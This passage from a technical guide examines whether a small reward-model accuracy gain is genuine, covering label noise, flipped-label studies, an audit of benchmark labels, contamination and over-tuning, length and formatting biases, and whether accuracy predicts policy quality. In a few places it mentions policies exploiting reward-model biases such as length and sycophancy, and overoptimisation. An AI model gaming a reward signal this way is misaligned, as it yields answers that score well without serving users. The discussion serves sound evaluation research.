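For $A = 0.63$, this gives $e \approx 0.245$. The highest reachable accuracy on HH would be about 0.755, and measured gains would be 0.51 times the true gains. The old model's 0.70 would correspond to a true accuracy of 0.892, and the new model's 0.72 to 0.931. The two-point gain would be a true gain of about four points, and the new model would make over a third fewer mistakes than the old one.

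| Agreement | Source | Implied label noise | Ceiling | True gain behind an observed 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56.1% | Wu, new raters and HH labels | 32.5% | 0.675 | 5.7 points |
| 63% | Bai and colleagues, researchers and crowdworkers on HH | 24.5% | 0.755 | 3.9 points |
| 73% | Stiennon and colleagues, researchers and labellers on summaries | 16.1% | 0.839 | 2.9 points |

The top row can't be right for the running example, because the old model already scores 0.70. Wu's participants may have been less careful than the original workers, or the shorter pairs may have been harder. The original workers may also have shared tastes that reward models can learn but that the new raters didn't have.

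The ceiling of 0.755 is also quite uncertain. The confidence interval of the 63% figure alone allows a ceiling anywhere from about 0.70 to 0.80. The ceiling would also be lower if the researchers made fewer errors than the crowdworkers, because the crowdworkers' error rate would then have to be higher to produce the same 63% agreement. With a researcher error rate of 15%, for example, the ceiling would be 0.69. Wu interprets the same 63% as a noise level of 10–15%, but equal and independent errors at that rate would produce an agreement of about 75% to 82%.

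Some pairs are also harder than others. Suppose that people are unanimous on 26% of the pairs and evenly split on the other 74%. Two raters would again agree 63% of the time, but the best possible model would also score only 63%. If the raters come from one population, the highest reachable score must be between 63% and 75.5%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

The summarisation data allow a rough test of whether labellers' errors are independent. If they are, 72% agreement between labellers implies that each is wrong on 16.8% of pairs. The majority of three labellers would then be wrong on 7.5% of pairs, and should agree with an equally noisy researcher on 78%. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The majority vote would not have helped if labellers had disagreed only on evenly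 split pairs, or if they had all made the same mistakes. HH has only one crowdworker's choice per pair, so the same test would need new labels.

Automatic estimates of label noise are harder to interpret. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for probable label errors, on five preference datasets. It flagged 39% of HH, compared with 1% to 6% of HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF. But the HH figure is a share of 321,600 single answers, two from each training pair. A mediocre answer that beat a worse one may look mislabelled on its own, even though the comparison was correct. The 39% probably reflects how poorly HH labels suit single answers more than it reflects the share of wrong choices.

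### Errors that a model can learn

The formula fails when the wrong labels have something in common. Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers often preferred answers with web addresses that didn't work. A reward model that learned to favour answers with links would match more of these labels, which would raise its accuracy.

To see how much this matters, let $g_c$ be the increase in the share of correctly labelled pairs on which the model agrees with the label, and $g_w$ the same increase for the wrongly labelled pairs. Then

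$$\text{observed gain} = (1-e)\,g_c + e\,g_w \qquad\qquad \text{true gain} = (1-e)\,g_c - e\,g_w$$

With random errors, a better model agrees less often with the wrong labels, so $g_w = -g_c$, which gives the earlier formula. Suppose instead that the new model does no better on the correctly labelled pairs and agrees with 171 more of the roughly 2,095 wrong labels. The observed gain is again two points and just as significant in McNemar's test, but the new model's true accuracy is two points lower than the old model's.

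Length is the most familiar example. A model can gain accuracy by favouring longer answers as the raters do, which happens on PPE's human votes, and it may favour them more strongly than people do. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits. When the improved version was shorter than the original, other people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

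There is some evidence that reward models trained on HH learn the crowdworkers' tastes. On the 320 pairs, Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed more often with the crowdworkers, whose choices it was trained to predict, than with the researchers. If the two groups had made equally many random errors, it would have agreed with both equally often. The researchers may have been the noisier raters, but on a separate test, each of the model's few confident mistakes was to prefer a thorough-sounding answer with misleading information to one that admitted ignorance. Training on choices that nobody fact-checked could plausibly produce this preference.

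### Flipping labels on purpose

Wrong labels in the training data affect accuracy differently, because they partly average out. Wu measured this by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 HH training pairs, leaving the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. Wu then trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters, five seeds) and Gemma-2-2B (two billion parameters, three seeds) as reward models on each version.

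Flipping 10% of the labels lowered DeBERTa's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Its average score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving when 16.3% of the labels were flipped. Gemma's gap halved at 32.6%.

The noise formula explains most of this. If people prefer an answer with probability $p$ and a share $s$ of the labels is flipped, the training data contain that preference with probability $s + (1-2s)p$. This probability moves towards 0.5 as $s$ grows, but stays on the same side of 0.5 until half the labels are flipped. The accuracy losses in the table are Wu's, and the last two columns show the formula's results for a pair with $p = 0.70$.

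| Training labels flipped | Accuracy lost by DeBERTa (points) | Probability in the training data | Matching score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 0.50 | 0 |

With unlimited data, a model would lose accuracy only in the last row. In practice, smaller gaps make it easier for chance to reverse the order of two answers. The models trained with 10% flipped labels ordered 11% of the test pairs differently from the models trained on clean labels, although most of these changes cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

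Real labeling errors may do more damage than random flips. Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping the pairs with the largest score gaps left the average gap largely intact, but flipping those with the smallest gaps nearly eliminated it. People presumably mislabel close pairs most often.

Wu tested whether the damage affected outputs by drawing 64 answers to each of 200 HH prompts from a small Gemma model and using the reward models for best-of-n selection. A reward model trained on the original labels served as the gold reward model. Selection raised the gold score by 0.335 when the training labels were clean, but by practically zero when 50% were flipped, even though the scores from the model trained on flipped labels kept rising as n grew.

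This last result is less surprising than it sounds. Flipping half the labels at random leaves nothing about preferences to learn. Accuracy also falls to chance, so the accuracy test would have caught the problem. The model did pick up on length, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.39 with the length of the answer. The gold scores also came from a reward model trained on the same data, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have rated the selected answers.

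In an earlier study, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets and described their performance as unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. But on HH, the four models kept only 79% to 93% of their best accuracy with 30% of the labels flipped, which would be a loss of 5 to 15 points for a model at 0.70. They also found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 fastest for HH and one other dataset, and suspect that HH had more noise to begin with.

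Both studies call such losses small, but they are as large as the gains that papers on reward models report. Interpolating between the rows of Wu's results, a two-point loss corresponds to flipping about 17% of the training labels, which is enough to halve DeBERTa's average score gap. Two models that differ by two points in accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well they have learned the preferences, though they don't have to, since a new model may differ from the old one in ways other than the quality of its training labels.

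### An audit with 114 models

The labels in RewardBench and its successors mostly come from the rules used to build the datasets. Lambert and colleagues built most of their pairs semi-automatically and then checked them by hand. Such labels can be wrong too. To look for errors, Land and Bikel (2026) compared the answers of 114 models, including six reward models, on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*.

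Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The version in the audit gives the probability that model $m$ agrees with the label of item $i$ as

$$P = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the item's difficulty and $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The probability is near $c_i$ for very weak models and near $d_i$ for very strong ones. On a hard item with a correct label, agreement with the label rises with ability, so $d_i$ should be close to 1. If the label is wrong, the strongest models tend to choose the other answer.

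Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items that fitted the overall ranking. They then fitted each item twice, once with $d_i = 1$ and once with $d_i = 0$, which makes agreement fall as ability rises. They flagged the 874 items for which $d_i = 0$ gave the better fit.

To check the flags, they gave GPT-5.4 strong models' arguments for both sides of each item and asked whether the label was correct, wrong or a matter of taste. It classified 81% of the flagged items as wrong or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others. Excluding matters of taste, it judged 95% of the labels wrong among the 200 items with the strongest signal. Ranking items by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the label did nearly as well (91.5%), so a team can find most of the worst items without fitting curves.

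| Subset | Items audited | Flagged | Share of fitted items |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 280 | 26 | 13% |
| RewardBench, Chat-Hard | 443 | 41 | 10% |
| RewardBench, Safety | 583 | 15 | 4% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 1,346 | 4 | under 1% |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | 380 | 37 | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | 112 | 23 | 21% |
| RewardBench 2, Math | 149 | 13 | 9% |
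| RewardBench 2, Safety | 337 | 24 | 7% |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | 407 | 42 | 10% |
| RM-Bench, Chat-Hard | 360 | 112 | 32% |

The shares exclude items that gave the method no information, mainly those on which all the language models gave the same answer. With these included, the share for RewardBench Chat would be 9%. A two-point gain on RewardBench's Chat-Hard section amounts to nine pairs, and 41 pairs in that section have doubtful labels.

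Many of the wrong labels come from the rules used to construct the test items. RM-Bench tests whether models prefer style to substance, and its Chat-Hard items pair a short correct answer with a long, well-formatted one containing an error. But some of the short answers are too short to be useful. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The answer labelled correct is a single sentence restating the task, while the one labelled wrong contains a working program. In Precise Instruction Following, a program checks whether an answer meets a formal constraint, so an answer can count as correct while missing the point of the request.

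Other errors came from older tests. One mathematics item asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the answer key carried over from the original dataset gives 150, and 240 isn't among the options. A last group of items has no single best answer. One of them compares two Rust programs whose relevant function is identical.

If nearly all strong language models prefer long, formatted answers, the audit will flag correct labels that favour short ones. This weakness matters most for RM-Bench. GPT-5.4 may have the same bias. Removing it from the panel hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but that doesn't rule out a bias common to all the models. Land and Bikel did read every item above a stricter threshold themselves, except the expert-written science questions of GPQA Diamond, and they call the flagged items a queue for review,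 not a set of corrections. The method also flagged six of 165 GPQA questions, probably because strong models chose a plausible wrong option.

### Contamination or over-tuning

Most reward models in the audit agreed with the flagged labels at similar rates. The exception was the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, one of the highest-scoring models on RewardBench 2. It agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers.

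About a tenth of the audited RewardBench 2 items are flagged. If the same rates hold on this benchmark, the extra agreement would raise the model's score by up to four points, twice its lead over the second-placed model.

One explanation is contamination, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as the intentional or unintentional use of evaluation data in training. It is common in open preference data. Developers usually look for it by searching the training prompts for strings of words that also occur in the test. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which describes an earlier generation of the same models, reports that such a search found 5,402 training prompts that overlapped with RewardBench. Scores went up when the developers removed the affected pairs and retrained, so overlapping prompts don't always inflate a result.

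For the second generation, Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a string of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt. They then searched for shorter matches in the prompts and answers together, and concluded that none of the new matches was real contamination. This makes plain copying less likely but doesn't exclude paraphrased test items. Land and Bikel couldn't check because this generation's training data are not public.

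The other explanation is over-tuning to the benchmark. Developers who choose their data and settings by benchmark scores will keep whatever raises those scores, including data that teach a model the benchmark's labelling habits. This can happen even if no test item enters the training data. Agreement with wrong labels is not enough to tell which explanation is correct, and a model may also share the benchmark's habits by coincidence.

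The textbook describes how researchers slightly change test questions to find models that have memorised the originals, and the same method could help here. If the Skywork model stopped agreeing with the wrong labels once the items were reworded, memorisation would be the likelier cause. If it continued, it would probably have learned the rule behind those labels. Either way, part of its score would not carry over to other data.

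### Re-scoring and relabelling

The team can start by recomputing both models' accuracy on cleaned items. Land and Bikel have published a list of suspect items to leave out of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. For HH, the team can use the version that Liu and colleagues made for *Elephant in the Room*. They asked GPT-4 four times which answer was better, ignoring the original label, and kept a pair if at least three of the four choices agreed. This reversed 1,376 labels and confirmed 3,475 in the mixed test set of about 5,100 pairs. They dropped the rest, including 175 pairs on which GPT-4 was evenly split and 34 with two identical answers.

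If the errors in HH are random, the gain should grow on cleaner labels, from two points towards four. If it shrinks or disappears, it probably came from the faulty labels. But GPT-4 also makes mistakes, and some of its reversals reflect different instructions, because it had to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally, whereas the crowdworkers judged one or the other. After exclusions, it reversed 38% of the labels in the harmlessness test set and 24% in the basic helpfulness set. The prompt template also put the originally chosen answer first, so any tendency to favour the first answer would have made reversals less likely.

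For this reason, human raters should also relabel a sample of the discordant items, on which the two models prefer different answers. The raters should see both answers in random order, without the old label or the models' scores. The sample must include both items that only the new model got right and items that only the old model got right, because relabelling only the new model's apparent mistakes could raise its score but never lower it.

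Let $r$ be the share of these pairs on which the raters choose the new model's answer. The corrected gain is $2r - 1$ times the share of discordant pairs in the whole test. With the original labels, the new model wins 599 of 1,027 discordant pairs, so $r$ is 58%. Discordant pairs make up 12% of the test, and 12% × 0.167 gives the observed two-point gain. If 24.5% of the labels are wrong at random, perfect raters would choose the new model's answer 66% of the time. If the new model has only learned the errors, they would choose it 50% of the time or less.

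Real raters will make mistakes too, and if they err as often as the original crowdworkers, they will arrive at 58% again. Taking the majority vote of three raters per pair would reduce the error rate from 24.5% to about 15% and raise the expected share to 61%. With 300 pairs, the margin of error is just under six points, which is small enough to distinguish 61% from 50%. But a majority vote doesn't remove a bias that all the raters share. If the team suspects that the labels favour long answers or invented links, it should have the raters check the facts and discuss the pairs they disagree on.

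## Finding out which test items produced the gain

Relabelling the discordant pairs shows how many of the new model's 599 wins are valid, but not what those wins have in common. The 171 extra correct pairs could come from the new model being better at detecting false claims, or simply from it giving longer answers higher scores than the old model did.

### Splitting the gain by subset

The team can start by counting wins and losses separately for each part of the test. Suppose the new model gets 194 more pairs right than the old one on the 6,221 helpfulness pairs of HH, a gain of 3.1 points, and 23 fewer on the 2,307 harmlessness pairs, a loss of 1.0 point.

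If 12% of the pairs in each part are discordant, the 95% interval for the change in harmlessness accuracy runs from −2.4 to +0.4 points, so the team can't tell whether the new model really got worse there. It can tell that the changes in the two parts differ, because the difference of 4.1 points is 4.9 times its standard error. The team has to test that difference directly, because a significant gain in one part and an insignificant loss in the other wouldn't show that the changes differ.

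A loss in one category of prompts may outweigh an equal gain in another. Frick and colleagues trained policies with nine reward models, then compared each reward model's accuracy on different kinds of prompt with its policy's later rating on Chatbot Arena. The correlation was highest, at 0.80, when they summarised each reward model by its weaker categories instead of its average. They suspect that training exploits a reward model's weak spots, though nine models is a small sample.

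The team should also divide each model's score gaps by their standard deviation, to put them on a common scale, and then group the discordant pairs by gap size. If both models have small gaps on most of these pairs, the gain comes largely from near ties whose order flipped.

### Reading the discordant pairs

Somebody should then read a sample of pairs, for instance 100 that only the new model got right and 100 that only the old model got right. A colleague first shuffles them and removes the labels and scores. For each pair, the reader writes down the main difference between the answers, such as a factual error, a refusal, a missed part of the question or just length. When the reader has finished, the colleague reveals which model got each pair right and counts the categories in both groups.

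Without this precaution, the reader will probably find good reasons for whatever the new model chose, just as Wu's participants usually defended answers they had rejected.

A sample this size reveals only large differences, of about 20 points. For example, the reader would probably notice if the responses differed mainly in length in 45% of the new model's wins and 25% of the old model's. To detect smaller differences, the team needs features that a program can measure in all 1,027 pairs.

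### Baselines that only look at length

In PPE, a baseline that always picks the longer answer gets 59.8% on all human votes but only 6.1% on the pairs in which the shorter answer won. Eurus-RM-7B beats Nemotron-4-340B-Reward on all votes, 62.0% to 59.3%, but loses on the pairs in which the shorter answer won, 39.8% to 62.7%. Eurus's lead therefore comes from the pairs in which the longer answer won, where these figures imply an accuracy of 75–80%, compared with about 57% for Nemotron.

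The opposite baseline, which always picks the shorter answer, is also worth running. PPE also pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one for questions with checkable solutions. On its Python problems, the longer program is correct only 31% of the time. Always picking the shorter program would therefore score about 69%, beating 14 of the 15 reward models and language-model judges that Frick and colleagues list.

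Some newer reward models favour short answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, collected school mathematics questions, each with a correct answer (171 words on average) and a wrong one (184 words), then had a language model pad the correct answers to 477 words. Padding changed how often all five reward models tested preferred the correct answer, though it should have made no difference. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance on the unpadded answers, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models preferred the correct answer less often once it was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

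In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave a DeBERTa reward model answer length as an extra input on HH, and its accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.75, a larger gain than the one in the running example. Yet the preferred answer is only 16 characters longer on average, or about three words. An input marking whether an answer was a refusal raised accuracy to 0.74, although refusals are about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. Averages can hide opposite tendencies, since raters may, for example, like refusals of dangerous requests and dislike them elsewhere.

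### A gain that comes from longer answers

The following invented table sorts the 8,550 pairs of the running example by length.

| Preferred answer is | Pairs | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Only new right | Only old right | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| longer | 4,500 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 427 | 92 | +335 |
| about as long | 900 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 63 | 63 | 0 |
| shorter | 3,150 | 65.7% | 60.5% | 109 | 273 | −164 |
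| All pairs | 8,550 | 70.0% | 72.0% | 599 | 428 | +171 |

The entire gain comes from pairs where people preferred the longer answer, and the new model is less accurate than the old one where they preferred the shorter answer. In 700 pairs, the new model picks the longer answer where the old model picked the shorter one. People preferred the longer answer in 427 of these pairs and the shorter one in 273. The longer answer's share, 61%, is about the same as its 59% share across all pairs of unequal length.

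Adding a fixed bonus for length to the old model's scores could produce much the same table. A small bonus changes the model's choice only where the old scores were nearly tied, and people evidently preferred the longer answer in more than half of these cases. If the old model had already made the best use of length, people would have preferred the longer answer in only about half of them, and the bonus would not have raised accuracy. The table is therefore good evidence that length helps to predict these labels and that the old model didn't use it fully.

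The raters may have been right to prefer longer answers, which often contain more information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which studies what happens when developers correct a single bias, concludes that longer answers earn higher rewards partly because they are more informative.

But the table doesn't show that the new model recognises informative answers either. It picks the longer answer in 64% of the unequal pairs, compared with 58% for the old model and 59% for people. Exaggerating people's preference for length can raise accuracy. A model that can use only length is most accurate if it always picks the longer answer, even though people choose it only 59% of the time. The answers in a typical HH pair differ by a few words, but a policy in training can add hundreds of words that say nothing new. To find out whether the new model would reward this, the team could pad some answers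 without adding information and compare the scores.

### Matching and regression

The 900 pairs of about equal length are the simplest control, because length can't explain a gain on them. The table shows no gain on these pairs, but the 95% interval is ±2.4 points, so a real gain of two points remains possible. Matching lengths more strictly leaves even fewer pairs. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of two systems on roughly 3,000 prompts, and only 100 to 250 pairs of answers differed in length by at most three tokens (words or word fragments).

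A logistic regression uses all the pairs. Let $P$ be the probability that a reward model picks the preferred answer, and let each $\Delta$ be the preferred answer's value minus the rejected answer's:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta_{\text{length}} + \beta_2\,\Delta_{\text{formatting}}$$

The team fits the formula to each model separately. The intercept $\beta_0$ gives the accuracy on pairs with equal length and formatting, so a value of 0.85 corresponds to 70% accuracy. The other coefficients show how strongly the model's choices follow each feature. If the new model has a larger length coefficient $\beta_1$ but the same $\beta_0$, the gain is probably due to length.

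To measure formatting, the team can count paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks, and calculate the share of the answer's words that also occur in the prompt, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) applies the length part of this regression to five reward models. On a test of utilitarian judgements, each extra token in an answer raised the odds that a model would pick it by 7% to 15%. Even so, accuracy at equal length was within three points of the raw accuracy. A strong preference for length can leave accuracy nearly unchanged because it helps on some pairs and hurts on others.

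The formula assumes that every extra token has the same effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which the relation between length and reward flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, so the logarithm of length may fit better. It also cites evidence that length is linked to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Policies that learned to exploit a reward model's bias toward one also showed more of the other, so the length coefficient may include some of the effect of sycophancy.

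### RM-Bench

In ordinary test pairs, style and quality vary together, and a regression can separate them only approximately. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) varies them independently. It has a correct and an incorrect answer for each of 1,327 prompts, both usually written by GPT-4o. For chat prompts, the researchers had the model insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they generated several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed.

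GPT-4o then rewrote each answer, so that there was a short version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Incorrect, short | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, short** | normal | hard | hard |
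| **Correct, detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

In the hard cases, the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. For example, on a question about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer that mentioned quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" instead of "superposition". Adding a few words about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the end of the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

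| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM_Qwen2_7b | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The last two models have nearly the same average but give higher scores to opposite styles. The Skywork model had the highest average in the study, yet it scored only 28.4% on hard mathematics cases and 30.7% on hard code cases, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. The hard chat cases are less reliable because many of their labels are doubtful.

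This design can also show that a gain does not come from style. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method that rewrites the preferred answer to remove features such as formatting and wordiness while keeping its content. Pairs whose score gap changes a lot after the rewrite get less weight in training. The method raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's RM-Bench average from 72.2% to 74.2%. Easy accuracy hardly moved (90.3% to 90.4%), while normal accuracy rose by 1.4 points and hard accuracy by 4.6. Three quarters of the gain therefore came from the hard pairs, in which style favours the wrong answer. On RewardBench 2, the same model gained only 0.1 points.

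### Rewriting the test inputs

A reward model's score may also depend on quirks of the test that nobody thought to check for. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct answer puts the result in a LaTeX box and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer", so a model can score well on these pairs by recognising the box.

Wu and colleagues looked for such weaknesses by rewriting RewardBench pairs in 28 ways, none of which should change which answer is better. Some rewrites add meaningless text or extra spaces, some paraphrase or introduce typos, and others target code, mathematics or safety prompts. The table shows the accuracy of two leading reward models before and after five of the rewrites.

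| Rewrite | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | internlm2-20b-reward |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 92% → 91% | 89% → 89% |
| Paraphrased prompt and answers | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% |
| Look-alike characters in place of ordinary letters | 90% → 59% | 88% → 53% |
| Mathematics answer formats swapped | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% |
| Comment "# bad" on each line of correct code, "# good" on incorrect code | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% |

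Skywork leads by three points on the original wording but trails by five on the paraphrases. Of the study's seven ordinary reward models, the one that scored highest on the original wording lost first place on 18 of the 28 rewrites.

Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model in the standard way. Averaged over the rewrites, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on Chat, from 70.6% to 54.1% on Chat-Hard, from 84.6% to 75.3% on Safety and from 86.6% to 65.9% on Reasoning. They then trained another version to give paraphrases similar scores. On Chat-Hard, it scored 4.2 points lower than the standard model on the original pairs but 3.6 points higher on the rewritten ones, so someone comparing the two on the original pairs alone would have chosen the standard model.

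A drop in accuracy after a rewrite doesn't always show a fault in the model, since few users write in look-alike characters and a paraphrase can lose the detail that made an answer better. For the HH gain, paraphrases are probably the most useful rewrite, if someone checks a sample of them for changes in meaning. The team would score both models on the same paraphrased pairs and recompute the gain. If the two-point lead disappears even though the paraphrases kept the meaning, the new model has probably learned something about the wording of HH answers that won't help it elsewhere.

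## Experiments on whether more accurate reward models give better outputs

Even if a two-point gain holds up on cleaned labels and paraphrased pairs, the new reward model may not pick better answers from the policy or train a better policy. To test whether more accurate reward models give better results, several research groups have used many reward models to select answers or train policies, then compared each model's accuracy with the quality of the result.

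These experiments usually report a correlation between reward-model accuracy and output quality, which is 1 if the two rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. A rank correlation uses only the order of the reward models on each measure. Most of the experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and their policies had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than the best current models.

### Ten reward models that take turns as the standard

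In an early controlled experiment, Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024) trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, randomly flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model then served in turn as the gold reward model, whose scores counted as true quality, while the other nine were tested against it, giving 90 combinations.

For each combination, they measured how often the tested model agreed with the gold model on answer pairs from RewardBench. They also used the tested model to improve a policy, either by best-of-n or with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. If $G$ is a policy's average gold score, they measured success as

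$$\text{share of the possible gain} = \frac{G(\text{policy from tested model}) - G(\text{starting policy})}{G(\text{policy from gold model}) - G(\text{starting policy})}$$

A value of 1 means the tested model improved the policy as much as the gold model did, and a negative value means it made the policy worse.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy often produced quite different results. For each of the ten gold models, Wen and colleagues also ranked the policy from the most accurate reward model among the nine, then averaged the reciprocals of these ranks (1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on). The averages were 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, which means that the most accurate reward model gave the best result at most five times out of ten for best-of-n and at most four for PPO.

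How well accuracy predicted results also depended on the choice of test pairs. Accuracy predicted PPO results better when the pairs compared very good answers with middling ones, and best-of-n results better when they compared middling answers with poor ones. PPO changes the policy more, so the policy ends up writing answers near the top of the scale, and the reward model has to rank those correctly. Taking all test answers from the policy itself didn't consistently make accuracy a better predictor.

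Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. But people have to make more comparisons to rank five answers. When Wen's group held the number of comparisons constant, the extra answers still improved the predictions for best-of-n but not clearly for PPO.

Accuracy on one kind of prompt predicted best-of-n results on the same kind fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.72 for code and 0.61 for mathematics. With PPO, accuracy on mathematics pairs was almost uncorrelated with results on mathematics prompts (0.15), perhaps because training on one kind of prompt also changes the answers to others.

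This design makes accuracy look more informative than it probably is in practice. The ten reward models differed only in random label errors, while real reward models also differ in base model, data and training method. On the other hand, Wen's group ran PPO without the usual penalty for moving far from the starting policy, which makes overoptimisation more likely and the results harder to predict.

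### How much two points should be worth in theory

Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect in the simplest case, in which a reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality, their formula for accuracy simplifies to

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \rho = \sin\!\left(\pi\left(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

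In best-of-n, a reward model then achieves a share $\rho$ of the improvement that perfect selection would bring. An accuracy of 0.70 gives $\rho = 0.59$, and 0.72 gives $\rho = 0.64$.

With 16 answers per prompt, a perfect selector would pick answers averaging 1.77 standard deviations better than a random one. The old model in the running example would average 1.04 standard deviations better, and the new one 1.13. If each model chose from its own 16 answers and a perfect rater compared their picks, the new model would win about 53% of the time. Correcting the accuracies for label noise, to 0.89 and 0.93, gives nearly the same win rate, because selection at that level is already close to perfect, so two more points of observed accuracy add little.

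Real reward models don't follow the formula closely, and in the best-of-n experiments some combinations of tested and gold models were far from the predicted curve. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell however strongly Wen and colleagues selected outputs that the tested models scored highly. With another, it eventually fell for nearly all the tested models, although the accuracies were similar. Independent noise can't explain this, so at least some of the reward models must have made systematic errors that led to worse outputs being selected.

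### Nine reward models and 12,190 human votes

Wen's group used a reward model in place of people, but in another 2024 experiment, Frick and colleagues had people judge the results. They used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each of the nine training sets they had labelled with different reward models. They put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, along with Llama models without this training, and visitors cast 12,190 votes.

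From the votes, they calculated an arena score for each policy. The difference between two scores gives the expected win rate:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(S_A - S_B)/400}}$$

| Reward model | Accuracy on PPE's human votes | Arena score of the policy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
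| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 1172 | 1163–1180 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| None (untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |

The first two rows closely match the running example. The two Athene models are 2.0 points apart in accuracy, and their policies are 7 arena points apart, which gives an expected win rate of 51%. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the win rate runs from about 49% to 53%. So the experiment doesn't show whether the more accurate Athene model produced a better policy, and any advantage was small. The more accurate model is also nearly nine times as large, so the comparison doesn't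 isolate the effect of accuracy.

In other rows, the less accurate reward model produced the better policy. OffsetBias is 3.3 points less accurate than the Llama-based Skywork model, but its policy scored 24 points higher. That corresponds to a win rate of 53%, and the intervals don't overlap. Four of the nine reward models, all of them popular at the time, produced policies that scored slightly below the untrained model.

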